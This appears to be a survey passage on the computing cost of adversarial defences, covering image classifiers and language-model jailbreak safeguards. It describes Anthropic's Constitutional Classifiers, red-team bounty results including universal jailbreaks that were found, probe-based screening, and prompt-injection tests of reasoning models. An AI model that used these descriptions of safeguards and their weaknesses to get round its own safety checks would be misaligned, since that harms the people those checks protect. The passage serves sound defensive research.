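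An attacker can fool a mixed classifier by pushing the robust network's margin below the threshold, without changing that network's answer, because the ordinary network is easy to fool. The mixed classifier therefore loses some robustness unless right and wrong answers have clearly different margins.

Bai and colleagues widen the difference by transforming the robust network's scores before they become probabilities. They standardise the ten or more scores for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1, flatten the low ones towards zero, and raise the results to a power. A single high score then stands out more, and two competing moderate scores become almost equal. The order of the labels hardly ever changes, so the robust network's own accuracy barely changes.

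This requires no training, only a search over 512 combinations of w and three other adjustable numbers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the search keeps 98.5% of the attacked images that the robust network classifies correctly above the threshold, and then minimises the share of the robust network's mistakes on clean images that also stay above it. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop. It needs 1,000 attacked images, and attacking them on one graphics card takes about one hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three for ImageNet.

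The table compares each mixture with its members.

| Dataset | Robust member, clean / AutoAttack | Ordinary member, clean / AutoAttack | Clean accuracy gained | Robust accuracy lost | Added operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% / 0% | 1.92 points | 1.36 points | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% / 0% | 7.86 points | 0.87 points | 39% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% / 0% | 2.56 points | 1.06 points | 101% |

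The trade-off is most favorable on CIFAR-100, where robust training reduces clean accuracy the most. The method adds relatively few operations on the two CIFAR datasets because the robust networks there need a lot of computation and the ordinary one needs little. The memory for the weights nearly doubles in all three cases.

These robustness figures come from a version of AutoAttack that Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixture. The ordinary network's 0-or-1 output has no useful gradient, and the flattened scores have little, so they gave the attack a smooth substitute to follow. When the attack had to follow the reshaped scores on CIFAR-100, the mixture appeared to have 42.97% robust accuracy, higher than its robust member's. Giving the attack access to the original scores lowered the figure to 41.80%.

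Some of the clean accuracy comes from the extra images used to train the ordinary networks, not from mixing. Bai and colleagues also tested whether a single network of the same total size would do as well. They trained a larger network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and found no improvement over the smaller one. But they kept the smaller network's training settings, which they concede were probably wrong for the larger network, so the test doesn't settle the question.

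Better robust networks are also an alternative to mixing. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 79 million parameters is about as accurate as the robust member here, with and without an attack. By their estimate of operations per parameter, it needs about 23 billion operations per image, a fifth as many as the robust member. A mixture built on it would need about 53 billion operations instead of 151 billion, though its accuracy would depend on how well the smaller network's margins separate right answers from wrong ones.

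Bunzel reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary network among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, at 4.27 points. But that gap corresponds to the 95.23% clean accuracy of an earlier mixed classifier from the same line of work, which uses an additional trained network to set the mixing weight and has 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy, a gap of 4.31 points, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.65 points higher than the earlier classifier's.

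### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification uses the extra computation to clean the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. The defender passes the image through a generative model trained on ordinary images, then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. In a common design, the defender adds random noise to hide the attacker's change, and the generative model then removes the noise in many small steps. More noise hides larger changes but also erases more of the object, so the noise level limits clean accuracy much as σ does in smoothing.

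The amount of computation depends mainly on how many steps the generator takes. If it takes 100 steps and each needs as much computation as the classifier, one answer takes as much computation as running the classifier 101 times. A smoothed prediction takes about as much, but comes with a proof of robustness.

Without a proof of robustness, the choice of attack is critical. Attacking the classifier alone doesn't test the defence against an adversary who also takes the generator into account. A full test has to compute gradients through every cleaning step and average them over many random runs. This takes a lot of computation, and a shortcut in either part can make the defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench excludes networks with random components, so its standard test doesn't establish how robust purifiers that add noise are.

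### Letting easy images leave early

Hu and colleagues observe that many images don't need the whole network, so they attach small classifiers, called exits, at several depths. Each exit computes label probabilities, and the image stops at the first exit where the entropy of those probabilities is below a set threshold. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one label has all the probability. The exits add less than 2% to the network's operations.

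An attacker can target any exit, so the choice of attack used in training matters. Hu and colleagues compared three attacks for training a 38-layer ResNet with six early exits and a final one. The simplest raises the loss at the final exit only, and another raises the average loss over all the exits. The strongest defence came from max-average training, which attacks each exit separately and then trains on the altered image that raises the average loss most.

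A network trained only against attacks on the final exit had 42.74% accuracy when the test attack also targeted that exit, but 5.58% when it targeted the second one. The table compares max-average training with ordinary adversarial training of the same networks. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy across all the attack types, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

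| Network | Full network, clean / robust | With exits, clean / robust | Operations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.49% / 96.31% | 99.52% / 96.43% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 83.62% / 42.29% | 83.79% / 43.32% | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 84.42% / 46.92% | 84.91% / 46.99% | 30.0% |

Hu and colleagues claim gains in accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. Their network with exits uses substantially less computation, but it improves clean accuracy by at most half a point and robust accuracy by at most one point. The way they measured robust accuracy also favours this network. For ResNet-38, they applied each of nine attack types to the whole test set and reported the lowest of the nine accuracies. A real attacker could choose the most effective type for each image, which can only lower the accuracy. AutoAttack, which combines its attacks in this way, would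 be a better test.

Adversarial training also reduces the saving. Without it, the same ResNet with exits saved 63% of its operations, because its predictions for most images reached high confidence after a few layers. The saving is an average, and some images still need every layer, so the network takes as much memory as before and its slowest predictions are no faster.

### Inputs that delay the exit

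An average saving holds only for inputs similar to those on which the designer measured it. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested whether small changes to an image, of at most 0.03 in ℓ∞ norm, could delay its exit from the network. They measured efficacy, which is roughly the average share of the computation that early exits save, and is 0 for a network that never uses them. A constant classifier that is fully confident at its first exit would score close to 1, and no input could slow it down.

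On CIFAR-10, the altered images lowered the efficacy of a VGG-16 with exits from 0.77 to 0.01, and a MobileNet's from 0.83 to 0.01. Accuracy usually collapsed as well, but in one version of the test, VGG-16 still labelled 81% of images correctly with an efficacy of 0.02. A defender who watched only for mistakes would have noticed little.

The damage can be larger when the network is split between a small device and a distant server. In Hong and colleagues' example, the device answers if the first exit is confident and otherwise sends the image to the server. It normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds. With altered images it sent 96%, and the delay rose about twentyfold, to about 11 milliseconds. The delay rose by half on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset where the device already sent 67% of images to the server. The paper's headline figure is a 1.5- to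 5-fold increase in latency, but that figure compares the added delay with the time the attacker spent on each image.

Adversarial training preserves part of the computation saved by early exits. The table compares different ways of training the exits of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, including the two that Hu and colleagues favoured. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under three attacks that aim to cause errors.

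| Exits trained on | Efficacy, clean images | Efficacy, delaying images | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% |
| Average attack | 0.53 | 0.32 | 72% | 35% |
| Max-average attack | 0.57 | 0.32 | 72% | 30% |
| Delaying images | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% |
| Delaying images and a standard attack | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 23% |

The robust networks still saved about a third of their computation on images designed to delay them, but they saved less on clean images than the undefended network did. Training on delaying images recovered most of that loss but removed most of the protection against errors. Hong and colleagues suggest watching instead for users whose images go past the early exits unusually often.

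A fixed compressed network avoids the problem because it does the same work for every input. Hu and colleagues compared their ResNet-38 with a fixed network produced by ATMC, a method that optimises compression and robustness together. The ATMC network had 83.81% clean and 43.02% robust accuracy at 56.8 million operations per image. The ResNet-38 had 83.79% and 43.32% at an average of 57.8 million. The two differ so little on ordinary images that the fixed network is the safer choice wherever someone might gain from slowing the system down.

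## Refusals, model size and computing cost in language models

A large language model answers requests by writing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Attack success is the share of jailbreak attempts that work, and over-refusal is refusing harmless requests.

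A language model that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is 0% whatever the attacker writes, because a refusal is a safe answer to every harmful request. A constant image classifier also gives the same response to every input, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, so its score is more likely to reveal that it is useless.

The analogy also fails because language models are tested for harm and usefulness on different prompts. Attack success is measured on harmful requests and over-refusal on harmless ones, so a model with 0% attack success can have any rate of over-refusal. An image classifier's clean and robust accuracy come from the same images, so a useless classifier usually scores badly on both.

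Random refusal is a simple baseline for judging a defence. If a model with an attack success rate of s is made to refuse a random share q of all requests, its attack success rate falls to (1 − q) · s, but it also refuses a share q of the harmless requests it used to answer. Halving attack success this way also halves the number of useful answers. A defence distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones only to the extent that it does better than this baseline.

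### Setting a limit on over-refusal

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It uses two classifiers that are smaller than the main model. One scores the request, and the other scores the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Each blocks anything that scores above a threshold, so lowering the thresholds stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations.

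The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping over-refusal within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot
- at most 5% refusals on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

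Without these limits, the best thresholds would block everything. Testing requires a benchmark like OR-Bench as well as ordinary conversations, because few ordinary requests look dangerous. A classifier that refused every chemistry question would barely change the average refusal rate but would be useless to a chemistry student. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased refusals more on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic.

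### From the prototype to the 2025 system

The classifiers learn from artificial examples. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates requests and answers of each kind. These examples are then translated and rephrased, and some are rewritten as jailbreaks. The list of permitted content matters for over-refusal because it supplies harmless examples that resemble forbidden ones.

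The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all the forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which met this standard on all ten test questions.

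The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, but it still did far better than random refusal. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model with only its ordinary safety training and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers. Refusing 44% of requests at random would have lowered that rate only to about 8%.

The table compares the prototype with two later systems. The tests differ, so the attack results don't rank the systems.

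| System | Test | Attack result | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Sample of participants' prompts | 14% without classifiers, 0.5% with them | about 44% | – |
| 2025 system | Artificial jailbreaks | 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them | 0.38 points more | 23.7% |
| 2026 system | 198,000 attempts by people | one serious jailbreak | 0.05% | about 1% |

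The fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38 points overstates the progress, because the 2025 system covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and attacks succeeded less often than they had against the prototype. That is still a large improvement, although the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

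The 0.38-point increase corresponds to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement of the same research, it wasn't statistically significant. Refusing 0.38% of conversations at random would have lowered attack success from 86% to 85.7%.

The 23.7% figure is estimated from Anthropic's prices per token, not from a count of FLOPs. In a sample of Claude's traffic, the average request had 19,323 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and the average answer had 607. One classifier reads the request and the other reads the answer, so about 97% of the tokens they process belong to the request. In the 2025 system, both classifiers were built from a smaller model than the one they guarded, which reduced the computation they needed.

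The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, and Anthropic describes them as expensive to run. Based on the same token counts, classifiers of that size add roughly 89% to the cost of an average exchange if an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% attack success rate on a fixed collection of jailbreaks therefore didn't mean that a determined person would fail.

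### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, partly because some harmful exchanges look harmless when the request and the answer are read separately. The single classifier was more robust but took 50% more computation.

To save computation, they then added a classifier that needs less computation to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a closer look, not a refusal. It used a third as much computation as the accurate classifier and passed on about 10% of the traffic. On average, the two together used 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the computation needed to run the accurate classifier on everything, and screening accounted for 77% of that.

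The final version screens exchanges with a linear probe. The probe takes the thousands of internal signals that the language model already computes for each token, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

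Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words. An ordinary loss would train the probe to give those words a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at position t by

exp( z_t / τ ) / ( sum of exp( z_s / τ ) over all positions s ),

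where z_t is the averaged score at t, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and +3, their weights would be 0.2% and 99.8%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore treat the innocent opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

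When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

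The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The previous design is a new version of the 2025 system, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

| Design | Relative classifier cost | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
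| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and well supported, although part of it comes from newer models and better software. Replacing the accurate classifier with an updated one cut its computation to a third, so moving from one classifier to two reduced computation less than twofold. The total of about 1% in Anthropic's summary is for a system that guards Claude Opus 4. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less computation.

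The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because serious jailbreaks were rare. If the final design were as vulnerable as the previous one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous design's rate. This is better evidence, but the participants, questions and rewards also varied between tests.

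No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours. The third design also withstood its public test, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals, based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. Relative to the previous design in the same comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests the system was right to refuse, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower.

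### Larger models without and with adversarial training

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms, so the larger classifiers were not simply refusing more.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models of different sizes into two-label classifiers, which decided, for example, whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Automated attacks then added text to each input to try to change the classifier's answer.

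Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

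Howe and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. A constant classifier would score perfectly on this measure, so clean accuracy matters too. Clean accuracy on spam was at least 98% at the sizes they list. On a harder task, choosing the more helpful of two answers, it was as low as 61% for both the smallest and the largest Pythia model, not far above guessing.

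In tests of Qwen2.5 models that write full answers, each increase in size improved resistance to attacks. The developer had already given these models safety training, so the benefit may come from how larger models respond to that training.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given robustness, but more FLOPs, because each example took more computation. Larger models also kept more of their robustness when the attack text was near the end of the input instead of at the very end. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning.

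For any one model, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more computation to attack than to defend, but no model in the study had reached that point.

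### How the cost of adversarial training grows with size

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used Howe and colleagues' published data to estimate how quickly the computing needed for defence grows. He registered his method of analysis before looking at any results, so that he could not choose a method for the answer it gave.

For each Pythia model, he counted the FLOPs spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until attack success fell to 10% and stayed there at the next check. Clean accuracy also had to remain within two points of its starting value, which rules out a model that has become a constant classifier. On the spam task, with eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the cost grew as

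N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation to reach the target. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, which corresponds to between 2.6 and 6 times.

Pythia's developers trained every model size on the same amount of text, so the computation for this original training (pretraining) grows in proportion to N. The defence's computation as a share of pretraining therefore falls as N^−0.40, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. An exponent of 1 for the defence's computation would have kept the share constant, and a higher one would have made it grow with model size.

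This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer examples but more FLOPs. The number of examples fell as N^−0.42, while the computation per example grew roughly in proportion to N. Total computation, the product of the two, therefore grew roughly as N^0.58, which is close to the measured exponent.

The other tasks have lower estimates, with wide intervals.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost for a model ten times as large |
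|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

The main weakness of these estimates is that training varied with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, to spend similar computation on each model, and the attacks became stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds and give an exponent of 0.25, but they are too few to settle the matter, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

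The computation required may also rise faster at larger model sizes. The spam data curve slightly upward, though the curvature is not statistically significant. The data also stop at 2.6 billion parameters, so extending the line to much larger models would be risky.

The exponent also depends on the attack. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, which favours the defence. When the models trained on a weaker attack, none reached the 10% target against the stronger one, so there was no exponent to estimate.

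Canale doesn't apply the result to assistants that write free text. For those, he proposes that any safety target include a maximum over-refusal rate, so that refusing everything can't count as success. He also measured the computation needed to correct other faults in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.89 for agreeing with the user's beliefs, so the exponent of 0.60 doesn't apply to safety training in general.

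Better training methods could reduce the computation needed at every model size. One option is to attack a model's internal signals during training, which avoids searching through possible words. Even then, eight attack steps take about two thirds of the computation, according to He, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They computed the attacks on a version of the model with some internal units removed, and trained only 0.0118% as many parameters as the full model has. This cut the FLOPs per training step by 29.6% on average, but moderately reduced robustness.

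### Longer reasoning as a defence

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI proposed longer reasoning as a defence against attacks in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). According to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), Zaremba's team told a model to ignore a marked part of its input, and attackers used that part to try to make the model produce text they had chosen. As the model reasoned for longer, the success rate of several kinds of attack fell towards zero.

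Extra reasoning helped much less against altered images. On images made to fool a different model, the attack success rate against OpenAI's o1-v fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest amount of reasoning shown. An attacker with access to o1-v's gradients could presumably do better by designing images for it.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help only if the model still understands the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. If so, reasoning should help most in models that are already robust. They tested a related prediction on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. Each image contained an unwanted message, and an attacker altered the image by up to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm to make the model repeat that message. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text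 in the image.

The attacker's loss in the table is high when the model gives the unwanted message a low probability, so a higher number means more robustness. The benchmark score comes from a separate evaluation and is an average over four sets of attacked images.

| Adversarial training | Benchmark score under attack | Attacker's loss, no instruction | Attacker's loss, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
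| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Image component only | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Image component and whole model | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust version. The attack succeeded against the undefended version even though the researchers had begun the model's answer with a correct description of the image and the model only had to stop there.

This experiment supports the explanation but is a limited test of reasoning, since one added instruction takes little computation. It has only two runs per setting, and the three versions differ in more than their robustness. A model that always refuses would also do well on the loss measure, because it gives the attacker's message a very low probability.

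McDonald and colleagues ran a more direct test on a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. They scored it on how many attacked images it classified correctly, so a model that always refused would fail. Longer reasoning added little robustness to the original model, but it added significantly more after they adversarially trained the component that processes images. They also found that less robust models began to benefit from extra computation when the attacker was limited to smaller perturbations.

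Reasoning adds computation to every request, including harmless ones. One example in the study uses 2,048 reasoning tokens, more than three times the length of the average answer in Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude's traffic. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, that much reasoning would add about 46% to the cost of the average exchange in the sample, roughly twice the overhead of the 2025 classifiers. Adversarial training of the image component requires computation once, during training, and adds none to later answers because it changes the values of the weights but not their number.
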